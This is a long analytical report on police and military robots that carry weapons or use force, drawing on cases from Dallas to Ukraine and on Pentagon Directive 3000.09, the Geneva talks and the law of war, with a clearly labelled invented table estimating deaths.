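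So the operator used force on a person twice. Using gas was not new, but pinning a man under a bomb robot had no well-known precedent. Pinning him was probably less-lethal force, though that depends on the robot's weight and which part of his body it rested on. The Dallas robot weighed 790 pounds, and the man in Lubbock already had a gunshot wound.

The police had a serious reason to use the robot, though local coverage treated the episode as slapstick. The alternative was to send officers toward a man who had just shot at them. Whether it was reasonable to drive the robot over him depends largely on whether he still had a gun when he came out of the window.

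### Two California machines in 2026

In June 2026, Sacramento County deputies found a wanted man in a dark corner of a garage, holding a large knife and not responding. They suspected an ambush. A drone team taped a vehicle-recovery magnet under a drone and flew it to within inches of him. The magnet lifted the knife out of his hand, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026).

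The drone acted on an object and used no force. It also helped deputies see that the man was barely conscious, not lying in wait. The drone may well have prevented a shooting, but deputies then sent a robot dog to clear debris and a police dog to seize the man. The police dog bit and injured him, even though deputies already knew that he was ill and no longer had the knife.

As in Dallas, officers had quickly attached something to a machine that wasn't designed to carry it. Forbidding all such improvisation would be silly, but the team could have taped on something harmful in the same way.

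San Diego police would not need to improvise to use force with their new robot, the Tactical Custom Armored Track Loader, or TAC-CAT. It is a tracked armoured vehicle with a claw, which an officer can drive from inside or by remote control. Moran writes in *San Diego PD gets more military gear* that the local SWAT association donated the $365,000 for it. The manufacturer says it can punch through a wall and deliver tear gas inside "in one downrange operation".

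The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy* (2026) lists breaching barriers and deploying chemical agents among the TAC-CAT vehicle's purposes, and requires the SWAT commander or a designee to approve each use. The city's Privacy Advisory Board reviewed the vehicle because it carries cameras, and approved it in a single sentence in its *Board Recommendation for San Diego Police Department’s Surveillance Use Policy* (2026). The city council then approved it unanimously, according to Police1's *San Diego approved to deploy new TAC-CAT* (2026). *San Diego Police to Add TAC-CAT Vehicle for High-Risk Incidents* reports that officials stressed it was a safety tool and not a militarised vehicle.

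It can be a safety tool and still use force. The claw acts on doors and walls, and the gas acts on the people behind them. That is less-lethal force, though a wall that comes down on somebody could easily kill them. The policy is mostly about cameras and recordings. On how officers may treat the person inside the building, it offers little beyond a promise that "all citizen rights will be strictly observed". (The department's general rules on force still apply.)

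San Diego approved the gas in advance, so using it would not be role drift. The approval shows what police now want robots to do, but not that the TAC-CAT has hurt anyone.

### Whether a robot has killed anyone since Dallas

No second deliberate killing by an American police robot is publicly known. Fortune (2023) described Dallas as "the only known case", and later reports do not add another. In July 2026 the EFF warned that armed police drones and robots were about to emerge. It did not mention a second killing, and it very likely would have if it had known of one.

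The absence of reports is fairly good evidence that no police robot has killed a suspect since Dallas, because such a death would be hard to hide from the suspect's family, the coroner and the press.

It is less clear why nobody has repeated the tactic. The Dallas Observer suggested two reasons, and the more convincing one is that the right circumstances are rare. A suspect has to be too dangerous to approach, too dangerous to wait out, and stationary long enough for a slow robot to reach him. The other suggested reason was cost, since bomb robots in two Dallas suburbs had cost between $160,000 and $280,000 and few departments would want to blow one up. Cost cannot be the main reason, because the explosion in Dallas only slightly damaged the robot's arm and bomb squads already own hundreds of these machines.

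Because the circumstances are rare, ten years without another such killing are also less reassuring than they sound. If such killings happened at random about once every three years, there would still be roughly a one-in-thirty chance of a decade without any. The record therefore rules out frequent killings, but not the possibility of one every ten or twenty years.

### A much larger fleet of drones

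Drones now outnumber ground robots in some departments. San Diego police reported 44 drones and six robots for 2025. The fastest growth is in drone-as-first-responder programmes. Police in these programmes keep drones at launchpads around a city, often on municipal roofs, and fly one to an emergency call before officers arrive.

Pilots normally have to keep a drone in sight, so these programmes need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency granted 976 waivers between 2018, when the first programme began, and April 2025, when the agency simplified the process. By February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies had received waivers under the new process, according to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026). These counts include fire services, and some police departments with a waiver have not launched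 a programme yet, so the counts don't show how many police programmes are operating.

The drones carry cameras, so their growth does not mean that police robots are using more force. It suggests that most departments want a flying robot to give them a view of the scene. But if police began to arm these fleets, weapons would turn up at routine calls as well as crises. Police use a bomb robot a few times a year, usually in a crisis. In Chula Vista, California, which has one of these programmes, drones often went to low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music.

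Drone software is also doing more of the flying, so that one operator can supervise several drones at once. If police ever arm these drones with pepper spray, that operator might have to decide whether to spray someone while also watching several other scenes.

Whether police robots move toward using force depends partly on manufacturers such as Axon and Skydio. Axon sells both Tasers and first-responder drones and has paused a plan to combine them. Skydio's chief executive has backed away from restricting how the military arms the company's drones.

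### Pepper-spraying drones in schools

Some American schools have installed drones that the Texas company Mithril Defense built to use force on people. The company calls the system Campus Guardian Angel. The pilots do not work for the police, but the drones are meant to do a police job in the minutes before officers arrive.

A teacher or other staff member sets off a silent alarm. Drones leave boxes near the ceiling in as little as five seconds, the chief executive, Justin Marston, told Central Florida Public Media (*Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters*, 2025). They start with a siren and an order to drop the gun, lie down and surrender. If the person refuses, the pilots use pepper spray. The drones can also ram someone at 60 miles per hour, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

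The pilots work in Austin, Texas. According to Government Technology, each remote team has eleven people, four of whom fly the drones, and the company recruits largely from military and SWAT veterans. It planned to start with four teams so that it could handle four attacks at once. A school employee summons the drones, and a company employee in another state decides whether to spray or ram somebody. Yona points out in *Pepper-Spraying Drones Deployed in Schools Raise Legal Questions* that it is uncertain who would be liable for a mistake.

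The company calls all this non-lethal, but that is doubtful for ramming. The drones weighed four to six pounds in late 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). At 60 miles per hour, one would have roughly five to eight times the energy of a 90-mile-per-hour baseball. A hallway may not leave room to reach that speed, and a light frame may absorb some of the blow, but a hit to the head could plausibly cause serious injury or death. The law would allow far greater force against someone who is shooting children. The danger is that the drone hits someone else, or that a frightened pilot or teacher misreads the situation.

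The company's best argument is speed. A company official told WSVN, a Florida television station, that school shootings typically last 120 seconds, so many are over before police can arrive in numbers. If drones can reach an attacker in 15 seconds, even a brief distraction could save lives.

The available testing mostly concerns whether the drones can reach an attacker. The company flew them for audiences at a school in Boerne, Texas, in January 2026, The Texas Tribune reported, and at Deltona High School in Florida that spring, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active shooter* (2026). Other demonstrations have used a mannequin as the target, which cannot show whether a real attacker would surrender, keep walking, or fire at the drone and hit students running away behind it, which is one of the EFF's worries. Blad (2026), writing in Education Week, called the approach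 "yet-unproven". Sonali Rajan of Everytown for Gun Safety, a gun-control group, told Michigan Public (2025) that the vast majority of school safety products have "absolutely no evidence" of effectiveness.

The pilot programs are unlikely to supply that evidence. A Washington Post tracker cited by the Inquirer has recorded 435 school shootings since 1999, or about 16 a year, in a country with more than 100,000 schools. ABC11's *Some schools installing pepper-spraying drones to help stop active school shooters* (2026) reports that at least nine schools are getting the drones. Even if each of nine schools faced five times the average risk, the nine together could expect more than a century between attacks. The pilot programs could show fairly soon how often the alarm goes off by mistake and whether anyone gets hurt when it does.

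Florida is paying more than $550,000 to equip three high schools with a drone system. The system was supposed to be running in three schools by the end of March 2026, but the first campus to install it, Deltona, which has about 1,700 students, did so only at the end of that school year. Blad reported that Deltona planned to have 39 drones in place for the following school year.

Students in Florida went back to school in August with drones on campus, according to *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* (LaGrone, 2026). Later that month, *3 states are testing out drones* (Martin, 2026) still described schools in Georgia, Florida and Colorado as planning to deploy them. In mid-October, *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reported that remote pilots could deploy the drones at Deltona and described the 15-second response as the company's aim.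 There was no sign by then that anyone had used them against a real attacker.

### Explosive drones in Haiti

Governments elsewhere have gone much further. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers marching toward Delhi. This use of less-lethal force against a crowd resembled the use in riots that the ACLU had feared in 2016.

Since March 2025, a task force set up by Haiti's prime minister, with help from private contractors, has attacked gangs with small drones carrying explosives. The gangs control most of the capital, Port-au-Prince, and police cannot safely enter many neighbourhoods. Human Rights Watch has reported that the strikes killed more than 1,200 people by late January 2026, including 17 children and at least 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to any criminal group.

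The count of uninvolved people may well be too low, since it is hard to establish who belonged to a gang in a neighbourhood that a gang runs. Gang membership also would not settle whether a killing was lawful, because the test in the UN's Basic Principles depends on the threat a person poses.

Haiti's government is fighting something close to a war, so these figures do not predict what police in Ohio will do with a drone. But they show how quickly a government willing to order strikes can go from having no explosive drones to causing hundreds of deaths. Haiti's government did this with small, cheap aircraft steered by people, without autonomous weapons.

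### Lethal and less-lethal force

The American record looks different depending on the kind of force.

| Case | What the robot acted on | Force by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County, 2016 | A gun and fence wire | None |
| Dixmont, 2018 | A house with a man inside | Deadly, though he survived |
| Lubbock, 2024 | A person | Less-lethal: gas, then pinning |
| Sacramento, 2026 | A knife | None |
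| San Diego, approved 2026 | Walls and doors, and people through gas | Less-lethal; no known use yet |
| School drones, installed 2026 | People | Less-lethal by design, but ramming could be deadly; no known use yet |

The record shows no drift toward lethal force by police robots. Dixmont, eight years ago, is the only known case of deadly force by an American police robot since Dallas. San Francisco's police asked for permission to kill with robots but were banned from doing so.

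Police robots have moved somewhat toward less-lethal force, mostly through what agencies and schools buy. In 2016, police who wanted to gas someone by robot generally had to adapt a bomb robot. By 2026, San Diego could approve a remote-controlled vehicle whose listed purposes included gas, and Florida could pay for drones that spray people. Lubbock shows that police also still adapt robots they already have to use force. Max Isaacs, whose Policing Project at New York University has drafted model rules, told Governing that he supports a moratorium on all force by robots until there is much more research.

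It is impossible to tell whether police use robots for less-lethal force more often than they used to. CBS News' *Using Robot To Kill Dallas Police Shooting Suspect Likely A First* noted a lack of hard data in 2016, and there is still no national count of what police robots do to people. A killing is widely reported, but a robot that pushes a gas canister through a window may not make the local paper. The Lubbock incident became famous because the video was funny. Uneventful successes, such as when a robot delivers a phone and the person comes out unhurt, also go unreported, so news coverage could overstate the harm as easily as understate it.

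A useful incident report would record why police sent the robot, what it carried, whether it touched or gassed anyone, what injuries followed, and what officers would have done without it. The last item is the hardest to establish and the most important, because gas from a robot may have replaced a rifle shot in one standoff and another hour of talking in the next. The Policing Project's model rules would have police report their robot deployments to oversight bodies. California's annual equipment reports are a start, but San Francisco's, for example, gives the number of deployments and their general purpose, which is not enough to judge any single deployment.

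Even video may not fill the gap. San Diego's TAC-CAT has at least five cameras, but under the department's policy they record only if a SWAT supervisor authorises it and the operator switches recording on.

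## How did military robots come to carry weapons, and who decides when they fire?

American forces armed robots years before the Dallas police did. They usually started with a robot used only for surveillance or for handling bombs, and added the weapon later.

### The Predator drone

The Predator, a propeller-driven drone, first flew in 1994 and went to the Balkans the next year carrying only cameras. Its crew sat on the ground, so an enemy who shot it down would not kill or capture a pilot. During the Kosovo war in 1999, the US Air Force fitted a few Predators with a laser that could mark a target for other aircraft to bomb. The following year the CIA flew unarmed Predators over Afghanistan, and people watching the video believed they had found Osama bin Laden. The available weapons were cruise missiles, which would have taken hours to reach him. The Air Force test-fired a Hellfire missile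 from a Predator in February 2001, and armed Predators began flying combat missions over Afghanistan that October.

The drone already kept its crew out of danger, so the missile was added for a reason other than their safety: it shortened the delay between seeing a person and killing him. Police at a standoff rarely need to shorten that delay, since a barricaded suspect usually stays where he is.

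American officials argued about the missile beforehand. Lawyers concluded that an armed Predator would not count as a ground-launched cruise missile, which a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union banned. Officials found it harder to agree on who would give the order to fire. George Tenet, who ran the CIA, told the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, that he had asked what the chain of command would be and who would take the shot. Senior officials were still debating the armed Predator a week before the attacks.

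### Guns and mines on ground robots in Iraq

The TALON is a tracked bomb-disposal robot that American troops used heavily in Iraq and Afghanistan. Its manufacturer, Foster-Miller, and the US Army built an armed version called SWORDS, with a machine gun on top. The Army sent three to Iraq in 2007. A soldier steered, aimed and fired each one from a distance, so SWORDS was teleoperated rather than autonomous.

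By most accounts, none of the three robots ever fired at anyone. In 2008 an Army official said that a gun had moved when it was not supposed to, and some news outlets reported that the Army had pulled the robots out. The manufacturer replied that the unintended movements had happened in tests before the robots went to Iraq, and that the robots were still there. They seem to have spent their time guarding fixed positions, which a gun on a stand could have done. The claim that they never fired at anyone comes largely from the Army and the manufacturer, but both had good reason to advertise a success if there had been one.

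Other soldiers in Iraq armed robots themselves instead of waiting for an official version. The MARCbot is a small wheeled robot with a camera on a mast, which troops used to look for hidden bombs. In *Wired for War* (2009), P. W. Singer recounts that one unit strapped Claymore mines, which spray steel balls in one direction, to its MARCbots. When the soldiers thought an insurgent was hiding in an alley, they drove a robot in and set off the mine. The story comes from soldiers' accounts and is hard to check, but the tactic closely resembles what police did in Dallas.

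The Army's testing could only slow down weapons that someone submitted for testing. If the story is true, the Army's official armed robot went through years of development without killing anyone, while soldiers fastened a mine to a scouting robot and killed people with it almost at once.

### Ukraine's supply robots

Ukraine has since used ground robots on a far larger scale than SWORDS. Russian first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by video and usually crashes into the target, have made the roads near the front too dangerous for trucks. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes soldiers who had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. Robots now carry food, water, ammunition and batteries over much of that ground, and bring back the wounded. One Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for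 33 days. The Russians destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre trip.

Ukrainian forces recorded 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* reports 31,769 missions in November, which brought the total since January to 203,019. Ukraine ordered more than 22,000 ground robots in the first seven months of the year, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*.

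These figures come from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, which counts missions through a system that gives units points for each success. Units can spend the points on equipment, so they have a reason to log everything they do, though specialists from a government technology agency check the results. It is also unclear whether the total includes armed missions. Farrell suggests that it includes strikes, but UNITED24 Media describes the same January number as supply and evacuation missions only.

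Most ground-robot missions are still logistics. Bidochko reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, about 95 per cent of robot tasks involve supply or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat. An officer quoted in *Drones hunt medics* put supply and evacuation at only 47 per cent of ground-robot missions across Ukraine, but the figures are not directly comparable because the first covers a single brigade and the second is probably older. The other 53 per cent were not necessarily attacks, since robots also lay and clear mines and do other engineering work. A soldier from the 3rd Assault Brigade, quoted in the same article, ranked engineering ahead of explosive attacks and fire support.

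Even if only 2 per cent of 31,000 missions a month were combat, Ukraine's ground robots would be fighting about 600 times a month.

### What the armed robots do

Some Ukrainian robots drive explosives into Russian positions and blow up with them, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, the US military academy. Others carry machine guns. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reported that one brigade had mounted an anti-aircraft missile on a remote-controlled robot so that the crew could stay under cover.

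In July 2026 an uncrewed boat carried a ground robot armed with a machine gun to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit on the Black Sea. The robot drove ashore and fired at targets. Two years earlier, Ukraine had sent commandos to raid the same place.

Attacks like this attract attention, but the robots are not yet very good at them. Robots have captured a Russian position, but RAND, an American research organisation, still thinks ground robots are better suited to support work than to the infantry's job (*Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine*, 2026). In another attack, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones beat them back, according to Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026).

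Bidochko argues that Ukraine's ground fleet mainly replaces labour and does not make the army deadlier, and her numbers support this for now. But robots can drift into new roles even while their original work grows. Ukraine's supply missions have quadrupled in a year, and over the same period the army also began using armed robots more ambitiously. A brigade that already has operators, repair crews and radio links for cargo robots has most of what it needs to run armed ones, as does a bomb squad.

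### Who fires them in Ukraine

A person normally decides when an armed robot fires. Bidochko explains that most of the robots manufacturers call autonomous follow a set path or steer around simple obstacles while an operator makes the important decisions. She quotes an estimate from the chief executive of Ark Robotics, a robot software company, that no more than 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

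Software is taking over the driving first. In November 2026 a Ukrainian National Guard unit presented a robot that had driven almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand and built a 3D map. Because the robot steered itself, the crew were free to watch for mines and Russian drones, Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*.

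The problems that make self-driving useful for cargo robots also push armed robots toward autonomy, though a self-driving cargo robot is not an autonomous weapon. Russia jams the satellite links that many robots depend on, and each extra robot usually needs an extra operator. A cargo robot that loses its signal can stop or continue to its destination, but an armed robot that loses its signal during an attack is useless unless software can pick targets, which gives designers a reason to add that software. Developers' current priorities include identifying hazards and possible threats, which is not the same as choosing whom to shoot but uses much of the same software.

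The robot at Kinburn Spit had what Bidochko calls an AI-assisted targeting system. Such a system may only help an operator keep a gun pointed at someone the operator has chosen, or it may find the person on its own. Her account does not establish which, so it is hard to tell how close the robot came to being an autonomous weapon.

### Letting machines make first contact

Kabachynskyi reports in *Ukraine's Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* that Ukrainian units have a slogan that robots go into battle first. US Army leaders have adopted a similar aim. General Randy George, who became the Army's chief of staff in 2023, and General James Rainey, who led the command responsible for its future equipment, both argued that the Army should stop trading "blood for first contact", meaning that a machine should meet the enemy before a soldier does.

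Having robots make first contact does not by itself require arming them. In US Army doctrine, seeing the enemy, hitting an obstacle and coming under fire all count as contact. A robot with a camera that drives ahead and gets shot has made first contact and shown the soldiers behind it where the enemy is. The sentry robot in the Dallas corridor had much the same job.

After finding a suspect or an enemy, though, police and soldiers usually want different things. Police send a robot to find a suspect so that they can take more time and perhaps avoid shooting him. Soldiers who find an enemy position normally want to attack it before the enemy moves, and arming the robot that found it saves time, as arming the Predator did.

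The Army is still some way from having the robots for this. Bidochko notes that its earlier Robotic Combat Vehicle programme stalled, and that a new organisation, Mission Autonomy, is trying again with combat engineering, logistics and "fires" (attacks with weapons such as artillery). The Pentagon committed just over $115 million to ground-robot programmes in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media. That is a small sum by the Pentagon's standards.

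### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on weapons that choose their own targets is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012. The latest revision listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* is from January 2023.

How the directive treats a robot depends on whether it carries a weapon and, if it does, on who chooses the targets.

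| System | Who chooses the target | Senior review under the 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed robot, even one that drives itself | Nobody | The directive does not apply |
| Teleoperated robot with a gun or explosives | The operator | Not required |
| Missile that steers itself to a target a person picked | The operator | Not required |
| Weapon that protects an uncrewed vehicle by attacking equipment, with a person supervising | Software | Not required |
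| Autonomous weapon that attacks people with lethal force on its own | Software | Required |

When the directive requires a senior review, top Pentagon officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. The developers must show that it works as intended under realistic conditions. According to Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona who wrote to the Pentagon about the directive, such weapons must also operate within geographical limits, allow a person to stop them and resist enemy manipulation.

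The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also contains a fairly good rule against role drift. An existing weapon needs senior review if somebody makes it autonomous. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its software, missions, surroundings or intended targets change so much that they fall outside the original approval. California's AB 481 similarly requires new approval to use police equipment for a new purpose. But the military rule concerns a change in who makes the decision to fire, so the senior review does not apply if a soldier fastens a mine to a scouting robot and keeps the detonator.

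Other military rules do cover such a payload. Lawyers review new American weapons for compliance with the law of war, and safety officials test them. But a unit that rigs up its own bomb robot in the field may never consult the lawyers or the safety officials.

### What the directive leaves open

As Horowitz pointed out, American policy does not require a person to approve each attack. Before the policy's 2023 revision, CSIS, a Washington think tank, explained in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that many people, including some in the Pentagon, wrongly believed the policy banned autonomous weapons. The policy instead requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

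Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised that phrase because the directive never explains what level is appropriate or who determines it. The criticism is fair, because a commander who approves each shot has exercised judgement, and so, arguably, has one who checks a map and then releases a weapon over an area for six hours. Defenders can answer that the right level of judgement varies with the weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to fire faster than anyone could approve, and a fixed rule that suited a robot in a village would make it useless.

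The exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles is new in the 2023 version. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that the change had made an armed robot dog easier to develop. Under the exemption, a person must supervise the weapon, and it may attack only equipment. But on a battlefield, people are often in or beside equipment. A robot that shoots at an approaching vehicle to protect itself would meet these conditions, and could easily kill the driver.

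The directive also leaves open which rank can approve a shot, although it specifies which officials approve the weapon. The rank depends on the commander and on the rules of engagement, the often secret orders that tell troops when they may fire. San Francisco's rejected policy, by contrast, named the officers who could authorise a killing but required much less testing of the weapon.

### The attempt to rewrite it in 2026

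On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The memorandum's stated aims included removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon then took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

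A week after the memorandum, Gallego asked Hegseth how a faster process would prevent the weapons from killing American troops, allied soldiers or civilians in countries that host American forces. He also worried that an enemy might trick a hastily built weapon into killing the wrong people so that the host country would expel American forces. This practical argument for testing should appeal even to officials who have no moral objection to autonomous weapons.

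The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for modest changes to the existing definitions. The 90-day deadline passed in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 version may no longer be current.

Congress has considered putting part of the policy into law, which would make it harder for a defence secretary to weaken. In the summer, a Senate committee approved rules on autonomous weapons as part of the annual defence bill. The bill would write some of the directive's testing protocols into law and make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It would also require human judgement, again without specifying how much. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of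 the provisions, said lethal decisions require a conscience as well as an algorithm.

### What states agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for 13 years. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties usually decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal.

On 21 November 2026 the parties agreed that experts should spend two years developing international rules, but they did not agree that the rules would be legally binding. The Science Diplomat, a news site that covers the Geneva talks, presented the agreement as an advance, while other headlines treated it as a failure. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations and that talks would continue until 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate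 on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the outcome to both Russian and American opposition. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

These accounts are compatible. The experts now have a text to write, which is progress after 13 years, but any country that dislikes the result can still block it from becoming a treaty.

Even a strong treaty would probably not restrict most of today's armed ground robots, because the talks concern autonomous weapons and a person steers and fires nearly all of Ukraine's robots. A treaty could still matter a good deal for future robots if jamming and a shortage of operators push armies to let the robots do the targeting.

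### Why the law of war makes arming a robot easier

The directive and the Geneva talks both focus on regulating the decision to attack and mostly do not restrict what a robot carries. This approach makes more sense for military robots than for police robots, because soldiers and police have different legal grounds for killing.

Under the law of armed conflict, soldiers may attack enemy fighters because they are enemy fighters, even if they are asleep, walking away or carrying food. The soldiers do not have to be in danger, and they generally do not have to give a warning or attempt an arrest first. Some lawyers argue that soldiers should capture an enemy when they can do so without risk, but the United States and many other governments do not accept this as a general duty. Soldiers may not attack enemy fighters who have surrendered, been captured, or are out of the fight because of wounds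 or sickness.

So putting a robot in a soldier's place does not weaken the legal case for the shot, because the case never depended on the soldier's safety. In policing it often does. If Micah Johnson had been an enemy soldier in a war, American troops could have killed him without negotiating or showing that he was about to charge, though they would still have had to consider any civilians in the building. (Whether killing at no risk to oneself is fair, even in war, is a separate moral question.)

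Soldiers may not target civilians, must take feasible precautions to avoid harming them, and may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. A robot can make these duties more demanding, because a commander who could send a camera into a house at no risk to his troops has less excuse for shelling it on a guess. Military law resembles the law on policing in this respect.

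The different rules also explain why robots that soldiers could arm with little legal difficulty can cause trouble when police receive them as military surplus. A machine gun mounted on a robot is an ordinary weapon in war, but police in a city would have few lawful occasions to use it.

### Where soldiers face the stricter rule

Armies do accept some bans on payloads. A protocol to the convention under which the Geneva talks take place forbids its parties to use lasers designed to blind people, even if a human aims them. States adopted the protocol in 1995, before such lasers had become common weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but allows it for law enforcement. Police in Lubbock could therefore use a robot to release tear gas into a motel room. A Ukrainian soldier could lawfully drive a robot carrying a bomb into a Russian trench, but could not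 use the robot to release tear gas there.

Surrender also creates a problem for armed robots. In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots. An operator who sees a man raise his hands can hold fire, but the operator won't see this if the video has frozen. Software would have to recognise a gesture that frightened people make in many different ways. This is probably the best argument for regulating who decides to fire, because an enemy soldier may become protected by surrendering a second before the shot.

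The law of war also forbids perfidy, which includes killing an enemy by making him believe that the law protects him and then betraying that belief. Pretending to negotiate under a flag of truce is a standard example. The Dallas police sent a bomb in place of a promised phone. Soldiers who did this under a white flag would commit a war crime, and even without the flag they would come uncomfortably close to one. American police have no equally clear rule against the trick.

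A Ukrainian unit that hid explosives in a robot marked with a red cross would break the same rule. Even without such a trick, Russian pilots may struggle to tell a robot carrying a wounded man from one carrying ammunition or a bomb. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a drone hit a robot that Ukrainian troops had sent on a 12-hour trip to fetch a wounded soldier, who survived.

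## Does taking officers out of danger lead to less force or more?

Police officers, unlike soldiers, are usually allowed to kill only in response to a threat to life. Sending a robot removes the threat to the officer, so police robots should lead to fewer killings. Critics expect more killings, because officers who can hurt people without risk to themselves may do so too readily.

Police have used force with robots too rarely for anyone to study whether taking officers out of danger leads to less force or more. The closest evidence comes from studies of Tasers and surplus military equipment, and from a few laboratory experiments, including one with a machine that appeared to crush ladybirds.

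### Why distance could reduce force

An officer who meets an armed man in a corridor has to decide quickly whether the man is about to shoot, and waiting to be sure could get the officer killed. An officer watching through a robot's camera can wait, because a shot would damage the robot rather than injure the officer.

According to Isaacs and colleagues, supporters argue that fear and stress impair the judgement of officers on the scene, so officers at a distance should make better decisions. They can hold their fire when they are unsure what they are seeing, which gives a trained negotiator time to arrive.

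A camera can also show that there was never a threat. In Chula Vista, police sent a drone after someone reported a man waving a gun. The drone's operator saw that the gun was a lighter and told the officers on their way. Operators there closed nearly a quarter of their calls without sending officers at all. Many of those calls were probably minor, but not sending officers removed the risk that they would shoot someone by mistake.

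The Chula Vista drone did this without a weapon. The argument that robots lead to less force depends mostly on time, a better view and the absence of fear, and an unarmed robot provides all of these. The main exception is the argument that a robot could get close enough to use a Taser where an officer would have to use a gun.

### Why police might use safe force more

*The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) describes an officer's choice of weapon in simple economic terms. The officer can talk, use his hands or use a gun. Each option takes time and carries some risk that he or the suspect will be injured, or that he will be punished afterwards. If a new weapon has smaller drawbacks overall than the gun, he shoots less. He can also end up using force on people he would otherwise have persuaded, if the weapon has smaller drawbacks than talking. Critics of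 Tasers call this "lazy cop syndrome".

An armed robot would cut the officer's risk of injury almost to zero, but it might also make him care less about the suspect's injuries. Isaacs and colleagues warn that operators may be more willing to hurt a figure on a screen than a person in front of them, and they quote a military drone pilot who compared the job to a video game.

The operator may also know less than he thinks. A robot's camera can miss a second person in the room, and the signal can freeze. An officer who doesn't know what is behind a door has good reason to stay out, but a bomb robot lets him act on a guess. The police in Dixmont did this when they set off their charge without knowing where in the house the man was.

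The effect is harder to predict when several people watch the same video and decide together. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that each person might feel less responsible, or that the calmer ones might restrain the others, and they call for more research. The Dallas case gives some support to both possibilities. A sergeant argued against the bomb before he agreed to it, and two officers pressed detonators.

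An article on the news site Common Dreams, written after San Francisco's reversal, takes the overuse argument furthest, claiming that risk-free remote force makes overuse "inevitable" and sloppy use more likely. "Inevitable" is too strong, since American police are known to have deliberately killed only one person with a robot. But hardly any department had approved its robots for killing, so that record doesn't show what officers would do if armed robots were ordinary equipment, as Tasers are now.

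### An invented example

A simple formula helps to separate these arguments:

Expected deaths = standoffs in which police have the option × chance that they use it × chance that it kills

The numbers below are invented. Suppose police in a large state have 1,000 standoffs with armed suspects a year, and that where they have a bomb robot, it completely replaces their guns.

| What police have | Standoffs | Chance they use deadly force | Chance it kills | Suspects killed |
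|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns only | 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 30 |
| Guns and an unarmed robot | 1,000 | 3% | 60% | 18 |
| Bomb robot, used patiently | 1,000 | 3% | 90% | 27 |
| Bomb robot, used as often as guns were | 1,000 | 5% | 90% | 45 |
| Bomb robot, used patiently but taken to more calls | 2,000 | 3% | 90% | 54 |

The unarmed robot saves 12 lives because it gives police time. If police arm it with a bomb and stay just as patient, it saves only three, because a bomb beside a person is more likely to kill than a bullet. If they use the bomb as often as they used to shoot, 15 more people die than with no robot. If police take the armed robot to twice as many incidents because it is convenient, deaths rise to 54, even if officers are no quicker to use force at each one.

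Police with the bomb robot would have to use the bomb in no more than 33 of the 1,000 standoffs to do better than police with guns, who shot in 50. They would have to use it in fewer than 20 to do better than police with an unarmed robot. The second comparison is fairer, because any department that can buy a robot can leave the bomb off.

The table leaves out officers, hostages and bystanders. Counting officers' lives strengthens the case for using robots but does less to justify arming them, since an unarmed robot also keeps officers out of danger. Counting hostages could change the answer. If a gunman will keep killing until someone stops him, more people will die while police wait, and a robot that can only watch can't prevent those deaths.

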